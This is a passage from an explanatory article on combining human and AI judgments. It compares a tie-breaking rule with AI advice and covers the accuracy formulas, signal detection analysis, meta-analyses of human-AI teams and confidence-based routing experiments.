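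The tree was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advised people (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It was more accurate in all ten datasets, though in one by only 0.2 points. The difference comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

| When they disagreed | Share of all cases | Advised people right in the end | Tie-breakers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
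| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

Advised people usually kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. Tie-breakers had no answer to defend, and they chose the AI's right answer twice as often. They also chose its wrong answer more often than not. The tree therefore gains 37 points on 21% of cases and loses 33 points on 13% of them, a net gain of about 3.5 points. (The published 4.45 comes from a separate statistical model.)

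The tree therefore reduces under-reliance but makes over-reliance worse. Compared with people who received the AI's advice, it was 11.9 points less accurate across all cases where the AI was wrong and 10.4 points more accurate where the AI was right. The tree did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. But advice would be better if errors on the cases the AI gets wrong did more than about three times as much harm as errors on the others, which could happen if the AI's mistakes were mostly missed cancers.

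If the answers were independent, tie-breakers would be right equally often in both rows of the table. The drop from 71% to 47% shows that cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too, so the formula overstates how well the tree would work in practice.

The figures for people who received advice are less certain than those for the tie-breakers, because in four of the ten datasets nobody recorded an answer before seeing the advice. For those datasets, the researchers estimated how often people switched answers by comparing them with a group that had no AI. When the calculation gave an impossible value, they counted it as no switching, which may understate how often people switched. This doesn't affect the overall comparison of accuracy.

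### Objections to the tree

Nobody in these datasets served as a tie-breaker. A doctor who sees only disputed cases knows that they are hard and may take more care over them. She may also ask what the AI said, and then her judgment is no longer independent of it. Measuring these effects would require an experiment with real tie-breakers rather than a reanalysis of old judgments.

The tree also uses more labour than advice does. The share of cases that needed a second person ranged from 20% for colonoscopy experts to 49% for people trying to spot fake hotel reviews. The advised people worked alone, so some of the tree's advantage may come from the second person rather than the rule. A fairer test would give advised people a colleague's help equally often.

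The tree's advantage over AI advice depends heavily on how accurate that colleague is. The researchers divided people into three groups by their accuracy without AI, using the five datasets that allowed it. The tree beat AI advice by 17 points when the tie-breaker came from the top group and the first person from the bottom group, and by 5.6 points when both came from the top group. It did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice when the tie-breaker came from the bottom group. A hospital that adopted the tree should therefore have its senior doctors break the ties, which would also limit the number of cases they see.

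The tree works poorly when people can barely do the task. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI, so a tie-breaker was about as accurate as a coin toss. The tree was still 6.6 points more accurate than people who received ordinary AI advice. But it was 6.0 points less accurate than people who saw the AI's verdict and were told how accurate the AI was, which costs almost nothing and doesn't require a second person.

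### What advised people would need to match the tree

*Beyond AI advice* also explains the results with signal detection theory, which separates discrimination from a general readiness to accept advice. The model assumes that people never change an answer that the AI agrees with. With *a* and *b* defined as in the break-even rule, their accuracy is

$$pq + p(1-q)(1-b) + (1-p)qa$$

This formula has the same structure as the tree's, but a decision to accept or reject advice replaces the tie-breaker's judgment. Suppose again that people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. With the published rates of 34% for *a* and 20% for *b*, advised people would be right 75.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the tree.

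Those rates imply a *d′* of about 0.43, which is poor discrimination. The model measures readiness with the response bias:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(a) + z(b)\right]$$

The value here is about 0.63, where 0 means no leaning either way and a positive value means reluctance to accept advice. If people became more willing to accept advice but nothing else changed, their accuracy could rise to 80.4% at most, and they would be following the AI nearly every time. With no leaning either way, they would need a *d′* of about 1.05 to match the tree. Encouraging people to trust the AI more would therefore recover most, but not all, of the lost accuracy in this example.

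The model correctly identified whether the tree or the advised people would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is not a strong test, because the researchers calculated *a* and *b* from the same decisions that the model was meant to explain, but it does suggest that the simplifying assumptions are not badly wrong. Explanations from the AI had no consistent effect on discrimination or readiness.

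### Whether the AI alone would do better

The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. This helps when both people are right and the AI is wrong, and hurts when both are wrong and the AI is right. With independent errors, the tree's advantage over the AI alone is

$$p^2(1-q) - (1-p)^2 q$$

which is positive only if

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

A person who is right 70% of the time has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Squaring those odds gives 5.44, which corresponds to an accuracy of 84%. If the AI is more accurate than that, letting two such people overrule it will do more harm than good.

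| Accuracy of each person | AI accuracy above which the AI alone is better |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

The real limits are lower because people tend to make the same mistakes. If two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the tree in the original example is right 78.8% of the time instead of 82.6%, so the AI alone, at 80%, is more accurate. In five of the six datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, people's decisions correlated more closely with other people's than with the AI's. The tree was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even where the AI was only slightly better than people.

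The tree does slightly better on the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*. According to the pooled rates, tie-breakers' decisions were right in about 21% of all cases (0.21 × 0.71 + 0.13 × 0.47). Following the AI in every disagreement would also have been right in 21%. On average, then, the second person's work raised the tree's accuracy to about that of the AI alone. The main argument for the tree is that at least one person has independently chosen every answer it produces. This matters because someone may have to take responsibility for each decision, as European law requires human oversight of some high-risk AI systems.

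The meta-analysis that Collins cited, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), had found the same problem with AI advice. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

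In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

The review's comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because its baseline is the better of two measured scores, which chance tends to inflate. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the review is evidence about advice and doesn't show how well fixed rules would have done.

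Experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse these experiments, and in October 2026 it reported 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI's score alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that comparison was exploratory and the studies differed in many other ways.

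### Choosing whom to trust by confidence

A rule can also divide the work by question, using the AI's answer when the AI is confident and a person's when it isn't. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026). GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online answered questions ranging from expert science to spotting deception. The researchers set the confidence thresholds using some of the questions and tested the rules on 952 others.

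The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of the people who answered each question was right on 49.9%. The best rules for combining the two were right on 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, more than the AI alone. The study was far too small for this gain to be distinguished from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a rule that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The actual rules achieved very little of this possible improvement because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On questions about deception, its confidence did not help predict whether it was right. Domain experts might have corrected more of its mistakes than these lay participants did, and a stronger model would probably have made fewer.

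Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's own answer was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. People tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.
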